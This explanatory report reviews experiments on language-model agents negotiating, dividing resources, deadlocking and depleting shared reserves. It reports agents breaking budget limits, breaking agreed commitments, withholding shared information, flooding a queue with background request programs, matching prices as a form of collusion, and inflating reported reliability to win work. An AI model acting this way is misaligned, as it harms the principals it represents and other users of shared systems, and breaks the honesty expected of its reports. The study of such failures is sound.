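The weakest models in the supply-chain experiment accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 percent of negotiations. The rate was 0.6 percent for mid-tier models and zero for flagship models. A program that calculates each side's profit before its agent signs would prevent these losses.

Agents make similar mistakes when they bargain over a single price. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models buy and sell cars, electronics and property from one another. Both agents had the list price, but only the seller had the wholesale cost and only the buyer had its budget. The prompts prohibited buyers from exceeding the budget and sellers from selling below cost. The table gives the percentage of all negotiations in which each model broke its limit.

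| Model | As buyer: paid more than the budget | As seller: sold below cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36 | 1.79 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.53 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.18 | 0.71 |
| o3 | 2.73 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 2.98 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.78 | 2.14 |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25 | 5.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76 | 7.91 |

These rates come from a demanding test that paired each product with five budgets, from 20 percent above the list price to 20 percent below the seller's cost. At the lowest budget, every possible sale puts the buyer over budget or the seller below cost. No buyer overspent when its budget was at or above the list price, so the rates would probably be lower in a market where most buyers can afford what they ask for. GPT-4o also had to judge from the conversation whether the buyer had accepted and at what price, so some recorded violations may be its errors.

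Large budgets also led some buyers to pay more than the list price, even though they knew what it was. In the conversations that Zhu, Sun and colleagues examined, overpayment often began when the seller asked how much the buyer could spend. The buyer answered, despite instructions to keep its budget private unless disclosure was necessary. The seller then asked for an amount close to that budget, and the buyer accepted. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5 and the two Qwen models overpaid at least occasionally, while the two DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini never did.

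Buyers with large budgets also tended to accept the first price they could afford. Average discounts varied by up to nearly 9 percentage points across budgets. Part of that gap is built into the test, because a buyer whose budget is below the list price needs a discount to buy without overspending. Still, an agent told to get the lowest price has no reason to stop bargaining just because the price is affordable. A principal could keep the spending limit in the payment software and give the agent only a target price, so that the agent has no budget to reveal. Zhu, Sun and colleagues did not test this.

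The choice of model affects the price even when both agents respect their limits. In 39 negotiations that every pairing completed, weaker buyers paid 1 to 2 percent more to a DeepSeek-R1 seller than DeepSeek-R1 itself paid. Weaker sellers facing a DeepSeek-R1 buyer received 7 to 14 percent less. In the supply-chain results, a strong model didn't always get the larger share. When each model bargained against a copy of itself, buyers received on average 40 percent of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50 percent with Google's and 70 percent with Alibaba's Qwen models. Qwen's flagship was good at creating surplus, but as a seller it kept only 27 percent against the other two firms' flagships. The models in the consumer market differed much more in ability, with some as old as GPT-3.5 facing reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1.

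### Negotiations that should have ended

The consumer experiment counted a negotiation as deadlocked if it reached the 30-round limit with neither a deal nor an explicit refusal. (Agents can also deadlock by acting simultaneously and blocking one another's access to a resource, which has different causes.) Deadlock was most common among weaker buyer models with low budgets, especially Qwen2.5-7B. Typically, the seller stated its lowest price and the buyer kept asking for a discount.

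Many of these buyers could not have afforded any price the seller was allowed to accept, so the deadlock destroyed no surplus. But it wasted computing time and would have kept the principal from looking elsewhere. Ending the conversation after two or three rounds without movement would limit that waste. It would also end some negotiations where another concession was coming, so the cut-off should depend on how much the principal would lose by missing a deal.

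Sellers can hold out for too high a price even when a deal is possible. GPT-4o-mini earned the highest margin per sale but made so few sales that its total profit suffered. GPT-4.1 accepted smaller margins, closed more sales, and earned 13.3 times as much in total as GPT-3.5, which sold often but at low prices.

### Agreements that the agents understand differently

Dividing several resources takes more explanation than negotiating a price, because each agent has to tell the other what it needs and which needs are flexible. Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, tested this with a two-agent game. Each agent has its own projects, which require particular mixtures of resources such as wood, stone and gold. The agents exchange up to five messages each and then submit their purchases separately. If their combined requests for any resource exceed the supply, both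 get nothing. They play four rounds.

The main experiment had 720 games with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash. Each model could find the best joint plan when it worked alone with all the information, so any shortfall came from the interaction. Letting the agents exchange messages raised their joint reward from 18.0 to 63.2 percent of the maximum in the games where their aims conflicted most, and from 56.8 to 87.2 percent where their aims were fully compatible. Even with messages, the agents asked for too much in 15.7 percent of rounds.

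Some of these failures began when agents misunderstood the rules. In one game, agent A announced that project C needed two units of stone, and agent B replied that it needed five of gold and one of wood. Each agent had its own project C, so both were right, but each thought its own list applied to both players, and they never resolved the confusion. Giving the two agents' projects different names would probably prevent some of these misunderstandings. But firms also use the same words for different things, so agents negotiating for them could make the same mistake.

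In another game, the agents understood the conflict but avoided resolving it. Agent A wanted six of the ten units of stone. Agent B also asked for six, explaining that this would let it complete a project twice. A suggested five each, and B agreed. With five units, B could complete that project only once and had stone left over. The agents hadn't worked out whether giving six to one of them would have produced more in total. Such even splits were a modest part of the problem, since agents bought equal amounts of a shared resource in 12.5 percent of rounds, and about half of these rounds fell short of the best joint result.

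Agents also forgot or ignored what they had just agreed. In one round, B proposed taking two units of stone and eight of wood, leaving eight of stone and two of wood for A. A accepted and bought that share. When B's turn came, it worked out its purchase from scratch, saw that ten units of wood would let it complete its project twice, and bought ten. The pair had now asked for twelve units of wood when only ten were available, so both got nothing. B's private reasoning did not mention its promise about the wood, and B had nothing to gain by breaking it deliberately, since A had already bought its share.

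A language model labeled the transcripts and marked a broken commitment of this kind in 41.7 percent of the rounds where agents asked for too much, compared with 17.1 percent of all rounds. These percentages are approximate because the model's labels agreed only moderately with human labels on a sample of 40 rounds.

Giving agents more information fixes only some of these failures. Yao and colleagues ran 120 games between Qwen 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini in which both agents saw all the projects from the start. Unresolved confusion about the rules and each other's needs fell from 37.5 to 1.0 percent of rounds, and wasteful even splits fell from 5.0 to 1.7 percent. Broken commitments barely changed (14.8 to 13.8 percent), and the agents found the best plan no more often than before. Software that copies the agreed quantities into each agent's order, or rejects orders that don't match them, would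 address broken commitments directly.

In the games with the most conflict, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini together earned 79.8 percent of the maximum, more than two copies of Claude (63.7 percent) or two copies of GPT-5 mini (68.2 percent). In 20 games between Qwen and Claude, telling agents to disclose their projects raised the share of rounds with the best joint plan from 20.7 to 28.8 percent, but asking them to think about the other agent's likely strategy lowered it to 16.3 percent.

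An instruction to disclose needs would help agents that share a pool of resources, because in the resource game a partner who knows what an agent needs can leave it the right materials. The same instruction could cost a shopper money, because a seller who knows a buyer's budget can charge more.

### The pull of the first proposal

People who negotiate tend to stay close to the first figure proposed, even when it has little justification, which psychologists call anchoring. Agents in the resource game behaved similarly, repeating an allocation that had worked but wasn't the best one unchanged in the next round 29.2 percent of the time. The rate was 40.7 percent when both agents remembered earlier rounds and 15.9 percent when one of them started each round with no memory. It doubled from 23.1 to 46.7 percent when agents could see each other's projects, because they settled on a plan early and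 stopped looking for a better one.

Anchoring can waste resources in mobile networks, where operators divide one physical network into "slices" for different services. *Mitigating Anchoring Bias in LLM-Based Agents for Energy-Efficient 6G Autonomous Networks* (Chergui, Carballo González and colleagues, 2026) simulates two agents that divide 60 MHz of bandwidth and 40 GHz of processor capacity. One represents ordinary mobile broadband, which tolerates a delay of 50 milliseconds, and the other represents a service for urgent signals, which tolerates only 10. The agents have five rounds to agree, and each can test a proposal in its own simulation of the network before making it. An agent that gets more capacity than it needs meets its delay limit easily but wastes energy.

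Chergui and colleagues describe anchoring as a penalty for moving away from the first proposal. Suppose a slice needs 20 MHz and its agent opens at 30. If the agent gives equal weight to the squared distance from the need and the squared distance from its first proposal, it settles on 25 MHz. The extra 5 MHz wastes power. Opening at 18 would lead to 19 MHz, which saves energy but may make the service too slow.

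In *A Tutorial on Cognitive Biases in Agentic AI-Driven 6G Autonomous Networks*, Chergui, Rezazadeh and colleagues (2025) address this by drawing the first proposal at random, usually a little below the estimated need. For broadband, the draw lies between 60 and 110 percent of that estimate and is most likely near 90 percent. For urgent signals, it can't go below 85 percent and is most likely near 98 percent. Over 200 trials, this raised energy savings to as much as 25 percent, which they describe as double the savings from fixed proposals, and both services still met their limits. Average delays rose because the agents gave up spare capacity.

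The evidence that randomness cured a bias is weak. The experiment used one very small model, with a billion parameters, and larger models may anchor less or differently. The prompt for the fixed strategy also instructed the model to open near the required capacity plus a small safety margin, which partly explains the high first proposals. The random strategy mostly made the agents open lower, and a fixed low proposal might have saved as much. Spare capacity is also not always waste. In a related simulation in *LLM-Based Agentic Negotiation for 6G* (Chergui, Rezazadeh and colleagues, 2025), agents that planned for average delays broke the strict limit for urgent signals 11 times in 200 trials. Agents that planned for the rare worst cases never broke it, but they saved less energy.

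### Withholding information that is free to share

A buyer has a good reason to hide its budget, but some agents also withhold information when they would lose nothing by sharing it and have been told to cooperate. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) put ten copies of a model in a simulated organisation for 20 rounds. Each copy has two tasks at a time, and each task needs four pieces of information spread among the agents. A public directory lists who has each piece. Asking and sending are free, and a sender keeps its own copy of the information. Every agent is prompted to maximise the group's total revenue, but each earns revenue only from the tasks it completes itself.

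The best policy is simply to ask for what is missing, send what others ask for, and hand in finished tasks. A program that follows this policy completes about 204 tasks. OpenAI's o3 completed 34, or 17 percent as many.

A low score could mean that agents ask badly or that they don't answer. To tell these apart, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. When software sends every necessary request, the agents only have to answer, so a low score suggests that they are unwilling to share. When software answers every request truthfully, the agents only have to ask and hand in their work, so a low score suggests that they are not competent at the task. The table gives the tasks completed as a percentage of the program's total.

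| Model | No automation | Automatic requests | Automatic answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 90.7 | 80.3 |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8 | 70.5 | 75.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6 | 18.6 | 95.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5 | 86.4 | 25.6 |
| o3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8 | 30.1 | 14.4 |

o3 could do the work when answers arrived automatically, but it completed very little when it had to supply them. Gemini 2.5 Flash, by contrast, shared readily but was poor at asking for information or handing in work. Yadav and colleagues also read the agents' private reasoning and found weak performers explicitly deciding to withhold information, although a model's stated reasons don't always explain what it does.

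The result for o3-mini is harder to interpret. Without automation, it answered 94.6 percent of requests, so it seemed willing to help. Yet its score fell by two-thirds when the software made the requests. Automatic requests go to every agent that holds a missing piece, in every round, so they may have changed the task in ways that have little to do with willingness. A low score under automatic requests shows that agents failed to send what others needed, but not necessarily that they refused.

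The two failures responded to different remedies. Models that lacked competence produced roughly twice as much when given an explicit policy for asking, sending and handing in. A small bonus for each truthful answer helped the models that withheld information. In a real negotiation, an answer may weaken the sender's position, so the bonus would also have to cover that loss.

### How people bargain in the same game

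Few experiments put people and language models through the same negotiation. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) recruited 216 people to trade coloured chips in groups of three. Players knew what the chips were worth to themselves but not to the others, and each made three proposals. They could keep their gains as real money. The experimenters then repeated the games with groups of GPT-4o agents, groups of Gemini 1.5 Pro agents, and groups of programs that estimated the other players' values from their past decisions.

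In the version with three kinds of chip, people captured 59 percent of an upper bound on the possible surplus, and the language models captured up to 62 percent. The specialised programs captured 74 to 80 percent across the versions of the game, even though others often rejected their selfish proposals. Language models and people got similar totals but offered different kinds of trades. GPT-4o offered cautious trades that gave the other side a large gain, and its partners accepted most of them. People offered trades that looked fairer but were rejected more often.

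Each group contained only one kind of player, so the results don't show how different kinds would fare against each other. GPT-4o's generosity did little harm to the group because the gains went to other copies of GPT-4o. In a mixed market, a person or program that bargains harder could take those gains. Both models date from 2024, and two newer ones, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, could not reliably propose valid trades in this game.

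People may reach agreement faster than agents do. Liang and Xu cite laboratory experiments in which people with private information agreed often and with little delay, which the experimenters attributed to experience, shared norms and communication. However, those experiments used different games, and there is no human benchmark for the agents' 2.98 rounds.

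## Why do agents block, overload or exhaust a shared resource?

Suppose ten agents share five identical machines. Before each hour, every agent decides whether to request one without knowing what the others will do. The agents don't bid or negotiate, so no price or agreement limits demand to five machines. If more than five agents ask, the system overloads, and if fewer than five do, some machines sit idle.

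Under a simple policy, each agent tosses a coin to decide whether to request a machine. On average five agents ask, which matches the capacity, but the number varies from hour to hour. Of the 1,024 equally likely combinations of choices, 386 contain six or more requests, so the system overloads 37.7 percent of the time. If an overloaded system still gives out all five machines, an average of 4.4 agents get one each hour.

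Now suppose the agents are copies of one model that reason the same way from the same information, so they always make the same choice. Each still asks half the time, but either all ten ask and five get a machine, or none ask and all five machines sit idle. The system overloads half the time, and an average of only 2.5 agents get a machine each hour.

| How the agents choose | Hours with an overload | Machines used per hour | Machines used per hour if an overload stops the system |
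|---|---|---|---|
| Independently, each asking 50% of the time | 37.7% | 4.4 | 2.5 |
| All alike, asking 50% of the time | 50.0% | 2.5 | 0 |
| Two groups of five take turns | 0% | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Independently, each asking 40% of the time | 16.6% | 3.8 | 2.9 |
| Independently, each asking 80% of the time | 96.7% | 5.0 | 0.2 |

In the first three rows, each agent asks exactly half the time, so the results differ only because of which agents ask at the same time. Taking turns works best, but it requires something that tells the agents apart, such as a number. Without it, agents with the same reasoning and information can split into two groups only by choosing at random. The last row shows that agents choosing independently can also overload the system if each asks too often.

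*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) gives a formula for how similarity between agents affects the variance of total demand. If *N* agents each ask for the resource with probability *p*, and the correlation between any two agents' choices is *ρ*, the variance is *Np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*]. For ten agents with *p* = 0.5, it is 2.5 if they choose independently and 25 if they always choose alike. Compared with independent choices, a correlation of only 0.1 nearly doubles the variance for ten agents and multiplies it by almost eleven for a hundred.

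### How alike agents' choices are

Copies of one model with the same instructions have little to make them behave differently. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes several experiments in which agents made the same choice from a huge range of options. When 30 agents started building a computer game at the same moment, 18 of them created a code branch named "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop where agents could write about anything, several agents across several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". In another experiment, agents had to build something impressive, and over half chose either a ray tracer (a program that draws images by following rays of light) or a compiler that can compile itself. Although these agents could talk to one another, those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

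These are striking examples rather than measured rates, and Anthropic expects more variety among agents that have different histories and run on different models. It still expects agents facing the same situation to behave more alike than people would. (In a pricing game, Anthropic's agents also matched one another's prices, which is a form of collusion.)

Anthropic also had agents manage queues of jobs for a system with limited bandwidth. The agents had no other way to coordinate, and they soon set up background programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. Anthropic doesn't name the model or give the number of runs, so we can't tell how often this would happen.

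Anthropic attributes the flood to agents thinking alike, but incentives could also explain it. If a free slot goes to whichever request arrives first, an agent that asks more often gets more slots. An extra request takes the sender almost no effort but uses bandwidth that all the agents share. Agents that reason differently could therefore also flood the queue. A limit on requests per agent would prevent this, as would a queue that keeps each job in its place, so that asking again gains nothing. Ethernet networks have long handled a related problem by making each sender wait a random time after a collision, so that they don't all retry at once. Anthropic suggests a shared forum where agents can agree on a protocol, but says that whether this works would depend on the agents' prompts and on how inclined the model is to collaborate.

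Agents can also avoid getting in one another's way by working on separate files. Anthropic had groups of up to 80 agents build a fantasy game in a shared code repository for 12 hours. In the 80-agent groups, agents running on Sonnet 4.6 submitted 876 sets of changes and those on Opus 4.6 submitted 980, but few became part of the game because they often conflicted and the agents then abandoned them. Agents on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high acceptance rate with substantial work on shared files. Keeping to separate files works if a project divides neatly, but it doesn't help when two agents need the same thing.

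### Agents that hold what others need

Agents that hold one resource while they wait for another can stop a system permanently, whereas an overload of the machines lasts an hour. The standard illustration is the dining-philosophers problem, which dates back to the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra in 1965. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If all five pick up the fork on their left at once, nobody can eat until somebody puts one down. The philosophers have no disagreement to settle, unlike buyers and sellers in a stalled negotiation. Agents that each need a graphics processor and a storage volume could get stuck in the same way.

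*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested five language models on the dining philosophers problem, with five copies of one model at each table. At every step, an agent can take the left fork, take the right fork, release what it holds, or wait. It sees only its own two forks and its own meals. A table counts as deadlocked if every fork is taken and nobody holds two, or if the agents fail to finish a set number of meals within 30 steps.

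| Agents | Deadlock, all moving at once | Meals per step, all moving at once | Deadlock, taking turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 0.45 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55.0% | 0.46 | 60.0% |
| Grok 4.1 | 70.0% | 0.44 | 25.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 76.7% | 0.27 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.0% | 0.15 | 0% |
| Random moves | 13.3% | 0.30 | 0% |

When all the agents moved at once, every model deadlocked more often than a program that moved at random. Each figure comes from only 20 or 30 games, so the difference between GPT-5.2 and random moves could be chance. The random program achieved fewer meals per step than GPT-5.2, Claude or Grok.

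Taking turns solved the problem for three of the five models, because each agent could see which forks the previous one had taken. Claude and Grok still failed often. In Claude's deadlocked games, about 36 percent of moves were "wait", compared with 11 percent for Gemini in the same setting. The agents held one fork until time ran out, neither getting a second nor releasing the first. Hasan and BusiReddyGari attribute these failures to a habit of waiting rather than to the classic circular deadlock, in which every philosopher holds one fork. Their evidence covers only Claude and Grok when agents take turns, and doesn't explain why Gemini deadlocked in 90 percent of games when all the agents moved at once. The paper doesn't separate those games into circular deadlocks and timeouts.

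### Breaking the deadlock

Hasan and BusiReddyGari then continued with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that deadlocked most, and changed one condition at a time. All the agents still moved at the same time.

| Change | Deadlock | Meals per step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 0.15 |
| Agents remember the last five steps | 90.0% | 0.27 |
| One round of messages before each move | 86.7% | 0.14 |
| Three rounds of messages | 0% | 0.56 |
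| Five rounds of messages | 5.0% | 0.53 |
| Prompt to predict the neighbours' moves | 5.0% | 0.59 |
| Prompt to wait a turn or two at times | 0% | 0.28 |
| Prompt with a fixed order for taking forks | 0% | 0.73 |
| Ten agents instead of five | 10.0% | 1.11 |

A single round of messages made no measurable difference, probably because agents announce their plans at the same time, so the plans can be as similar as the moves would have been. With more rounds, some agents can change their plans after reading the others'. After three rounds, Gemini's agents did what they had announced 76 percent of the time, which was enough to prevent deadlock in all 20 games. The discussion required four to five times as many calls to the model. One round didn't help Llama 4 Maverick either. It deadlocked in 93.3 percent of games with messages and 76.7 percent without.

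The fixed order requires nothing extra to run. Even-numbered agents take the right fork first, and odd-numbered agents take the left fork first. Some neighbours therefore reach first for the same fork. The one that misses it waits without holding a fork, so all five can never hold one fork each. This rule produced the most meals of any change at a table of five, but the agents shared them less equally than with three rounds of discussion. The fixed order scored 0.41 and discussion scored 0.69, on a scale where 1 means that every agent ate the same amount.

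Telling agents to sometimes wait a turn or two also prevented deadlock, because they no longer all reached for a fork at once, but they ate far fewer meals. Telling them to predict their neighbours' moves prevented deadlock nearly as well and reduced the number of meals less. The best move here depends on what the others do, unlike in second-price auctions, where similar advice made bids worse. The prediction prompt also suggested waiting if everyone seemed likely to grab a fork, so some of the improvement may come from that hint rather than from the predictions.

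Doubling the group from five agents to ten helped because a circular deadlock occurs only when every agent is holding one fork. If the copies had always made the same choice, group size would have made no difference, so their choices must have varied somewhat.

Hasan and BusiReddyGari conclude from these results that the protocol, not the model's capability, determines whether agents deadlock. This goes further than the evidence, because they tested most of the changes on a single model, and the five models' deadlock rates under the standard protocol ranged from 25 to 90 percent. They also ran only 20 games per change, so a measured rate of zero could reflect a true rate of up to 16 percent. Still, the fixed order is an easy precaution for an operator, and software could enforce it. Software could also give an agent both resources or neither, so that no agent holds one while waiting for the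 other.

### Whether more capable agents cause more overloads

The paper that supplied the variance formula tested agents in a small version of the shared-machine problem, which economists call the El Farol bar problem, after a bar that people enjoy only when it isn't crowded. In each round, three or four agents decide whether to request one unit from a system with a capacity of one or two. They can't communicate, but they see how many agents made requests in each of the last five to ten rounds. An agent scores a point if it makes a request and the system doesn't overload, or if it stays out and the system does. Otherwise it loses a point.

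With four agents and a capacity of two, groups of larger models (GPT-4-turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) overloaded the system in 72.5 percent of rounds. Groups of smaller models (GPT-3.5-turbo, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku) overloaded it in 53.8 percent. If each agent decided whether to use the resource by tossing a coin, the rate would be 31.25 percent. Mori and Johnson present this as evidence that more capable agents cause more failures.

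The design only weakly supports that claim. The 43 runs differed in several ways besides model size, including the personalities that the prompts assigned to agents and how the experimenters added randomness. Mori and Johnson acknowledge this, and they report no margins of error. Overload rates varied widely with personality. In groups of three larger models with a capacity of one, cautious agents overloaded the system in 25 percent of rounds, contrarians in 70 percent, agents that expected recent patterns to continue in 81 percent, and optimists in 89 percent. A different mix of personalities could therefore explain the gap of 19 percentage points between larger and smaller models.

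The coin toss is also a poor standard for judging how well the agents followed their instructions, because they were told to maximise their own scores. Suppose three of the four agents toss coins. If the fourth asks, it scores when at most one of the others asks, which happens half the time. If it stays out, it scores only when all three others ask, which happens one time in eight, so it does better by asking. When all four agents ask with the same probability, none can gain by changing its own if that probability is about 65 percent, and the system then overloads about 57 percent of the time. The smaller models' overload rate of 53.8 percent is close to this, so much of the overload may come from the scoring rule. The larger models' rate of 72.5 percent is higher than self-interest would explain.

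Mori and Johnson suggest that the agents overload the system because similar reasoning synchronises their choices, but their own measurements show little synchrony. They calculated how many independent agents each group was equivalent to. Groups of three with a shared personality scored between 2.88 and 2.98, where 3 means no correlation. The results can also be explained without synchrony, since three independent agents that each ask in 80 percent of rounds would overload a system with a capacity of one about 90 percent of the time, which is close to the optimists' rate. These agents seem to have shared a strong tendency to ask, with each agent's choice in a given round largely independent of the others'.

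Some of the paper's figures are also hard to reconcile. With four agents and a capacity of two, an overload requires at least three agents to ask for the resource, so an overload rate of 72.5 percent means that the average agent contributed to an overload in at least 54 percent of rounds. But when Mori and Johnson sorted agents by behaviour, 19 of the 20 agents in the four-agent runs with larger models fell into a category of 42 agents who contributed to an overload in only 21 percent of rounds on average. The two figures can't both be right if they describe the same runs.

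An agent can also ask for the resource too rarely. One category of 38 agents asked in only 20 percent of rounds, and their longest stretches without a unit averaged 73.5 rounds. An operator who watched only for overloads would miss this. Mori and Johnson recommend letting the language model set priorities while a random procedure decides individual requests. A rota would work better still if the operator can number the agents, because even agents that toss coins overload this system in nearly a third of rounds.

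### Resources that grow back

Overloading shared machines for an hour doesn't reduce their capacity in the next hour, but taking too much of a resource that renews itself leaves less for later. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five agents share a lake, a pasture or a clean river for up to 12 months. The lake holds at most 100 tons of fish, and whatever remains after each month's catch doubles, up to that limit. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the stock collapses permanently.

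If the lake holds *h* tons and the agents catch *x* in total, it holds 2(*h* − *x*) the next month, up to the limit. The stock therefore doesn't shrink if the agents take at most half of it. From a full lake, that is 50 tons a month, or 10 each, which gives every agent 120 tons over the year. If they empty the lake in the first month, each gets an average of 20. Even a small excess depletes the stock quickly. If each agent takes 12 tons a month, the stock falls from 100 to 80 and then to 40, which is too little for everyone to take 12 in the third month.

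GPT-4o did best of the fifteen models tested, but its groups kept the resource going for the full year in only 53 percent of runs. The figure was 47 percent for Claude 3 Opus, 40 percent for GPT-4-turbo, 20 percent for Qwen-110B, 7 percent for GPT-4 and zero for the other ten. Four of those ten, including Llama-3-70B and Claude 3 Haiku, used up the resource at the first harvest in every run, before the agents' first discussion. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the survival rates are weak evidence about current ones.

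In GovSim, agents choose their catches privately and at the same time, then see what everyone took and talk freely. When Piatti and colleagues removed the discussion for the four best models, overuse rose by 22 percent. In most conversations, the agents had agreed on a limit at or below what the stock could sustain.

A change to the prompt also helped groups last longer, by four months on average. Piatti and colleagues added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount. They based the change on universalization, a form of moral reasoning in which people ask what would happen if everybody acted the same way. But the sentence included the sustainable limit, so the improvement may simply come from giving agents a number they had failed to work out.

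### An energy reserve under scarcity

In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested newer models with a resource that regrows more gradually. Four copies of a model each manage a household that produces surplus electricity by day and needs power at night. An agent can store its surplus in a private battery, contribute some of it to a shared reserve, switch off part of its demand, or draw on the reserve. If the reserve runs short, each agent gets the same fraction of what it requested, and the public grid supplies the rest.

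The reserve regrows each day by *rS*(1 − *S*/*K*), where *S* is the energy in it, *K* is its capacity and *r* is the growth rate. Regrowth is zero when the reserve is empty or full and peaks at *rK*/4 when it is half full. Every run starts with 30 kilowatt-hours (kWh) in the reserve and a capacity of 60 kWh, which heavy use can lower. After using their own surplus, the four households together need 11 kWh from the reserve each night. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues varied only the growth rate, setting peak regrowth above, equal to or below this need.

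Suppose peak regrowth is 9.17 kWh and the agents draw 11 kWh every night. The shortfall on the first night is less than 2 kWh, but a lower reserve regrows more slowly, so the losses get larger. If we ignore contributions and wear, the reserve would run dry on the tenth night. To prevent this, each household would have to cut its use by only about 0.46 kWh per night, out of a total demand of 10 kWh.

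The table shows how far the reserve stayed below the half-full level, where regrowth is fastest, as an average percentage over 24 rounds.

| Model | Peak regrowth 13.75 kWh | 11.00 kWh | 10.00 kWh | 9.17 kWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0 | 0 | 13.2 | 39.4 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0 | 0.5 | 24.1 | 45.5 |
| Grok-4.3 | 0 | 0 | 35.5 | 57.6 |

The agents maintained the reserve when regrowth could cover their need. At the lowest growth rate, 29 of 30 groups almost emptied it, and the average round in which this happened ranged from 14 for Grok to 20 for GPT. These groups then had to fall back on grid power, with 93 to 99 percent of that use coming in the last 12 rounds. Faster regrowth didn't help when Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues raised demand in proportion.

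The agents couldn't talk to each other or see what the others had taken. Each had instructions to keep its own household supplied for as long as the run lasted. The prompt included a warning that heavy use could reduce future capacity for the whole group, but no instruction to preserve the reserve. The experiment didn't test communication or other prompts, so it is unknown whether the remedies that worked in GovSim would have worked here.

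### Poor foresight or unwillingness to hold back

An agent may take too much of a shared resource, such as energy or fish, because it doesn't foresee the consequences, or because it foresees them and takes too much anyway. It may also be willing to hold back but expect the others to take whatever it leaves. Depletion alone doesn't show which of these was the cause.

Poor foresight seems to have been a large part of the problem for the models in GovSim. Piatti and colleagues tested each model on the harvesting decision alone, without discussion, and none chose a sustainable amount more than 30 percent of the time. Scores on this test accounted for 92 percent of the variation in how long the models' groups lasted. The correlation doesn't prove that foresight was the cause, since models that plan well also tend to be better at other things, such as negotiating. But the large improvement from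 stating the limit in the prompt also suggests that poor foresight contributed.

Piatti and colleagues also added a newcomer to an established group of four GPT-4o agents and instructed it to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The share of runs that lasted the full year fell from 53 to 33 percent, and the catches became much less equal. In one successful run, the newcomer took a lot at first but cut back after the others talked to it. Discussion can therefore restrain a greedy agent, but not reliably. In the main experiment, only about 1 percent of messages excused or punished anyone's behaviour, so agents that took too much seldom faced consequences.

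The energy results are harder to interpret. Setting Gemini to reason for longer reduced its average shortfall from 45.5 to 10.2 percent, which suggests that it hadn't been planning far enough ahead. The same change made no reliable difference to GPT or Grok, so either longer reasoning didn't improve their planning or their shortfalls had another cause.

Whether self-interested agents deplete a reserve depends on how much they value their own future supply, so self-interest alone doesn't explain the depletion. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that selfish agents preserve the reserve if they value each round at 95 percent of the one before, which makes supply ten rounds ahead worth about 60 percent of supply now. At 90 percent per round, supply ten rounds ahead is worth about 35 percent of supply now, and the agents drain the reserve. The language models' results resembled those of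 selfish agents that value each round at between 90 and 92 percent of the one before.

This comparison doesn't measure how patient the models are. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues point out that limited planning, a poor understanding of regrowth or a failure to coordinate could all produce the same pattern. The calculation also assumes that the reserve will be needed indefinitely, but the runs ended after 24 rounds, a limit the agents didn't know.

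A further experiment could separate the explanations. One group of agents would see a forecast of the reserve if everyone kept drawing at the current rate. A second group would see the same forecast and also face a binding limit on every agent's withdrawals. If the forecast alone saved the reserve, the agents had lacked foresight. If the reserve survived only when the limit was added, they had been unwilling to hold back or had not trusted the others to do so.

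An operator that knows how the resource regrows can calculate the sustainable total and cap each agent's share, which works whatever the cause of the overuse. Where no operator has that authority, the agents have to restrain one another, for example through contracts or reputation.

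## Do agents overstate their capacity and reliability to win work?

Suppose the owner of the computing block also has a job to assign, such as cleaning a dataset, and a correct result is worth 100. Agent D would succeed 80 percent of the time and agent E 60 percent. The owner runs a contract net, asking both agents how likely they are to succeed and giving the job to whichever states the higher probability. The winner earns a fee of 20 whether or not its result is correct.

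If both report accurately, D gets the job and the result is worth 80 on average. If E reports 90 percent instead, E gets the job and the average value falls to 60. E collects the fee and loses nothing when it fails. D lost the job because it reported accurately, so it has a reason to exaggerate next time. The reports soon become useless, as they did when the computing block was free.

E may believe its chance of success is 60 percent but report 90 to get the fee, which is strategic inflation. Or it may sincerely believe its chance is 90 percent, which is honest overconfidence, a failure of calibration (the agreement between stated confidence and the actual frequency of success). The owner loses the same amount either way, but the remedies differ. A truthful mechanism would get an inflating E to report 60, but an overconfident E would still report 90. Teaching E to judge its chances better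 would correct the overconfidence but not remove the incentive to inflate.

Agents can also misstate things other than their reliability, and some of these are much easier to check.

| Report | When misstating it pays | What can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity: how much the agent can handle | Overstating it, if larger agents get more work | A load test |
| Cost: what the job uses up | Understating it to win, if the agent can bill extra later; overstating it, if the fee covers stated costs | Price lists and usage records |
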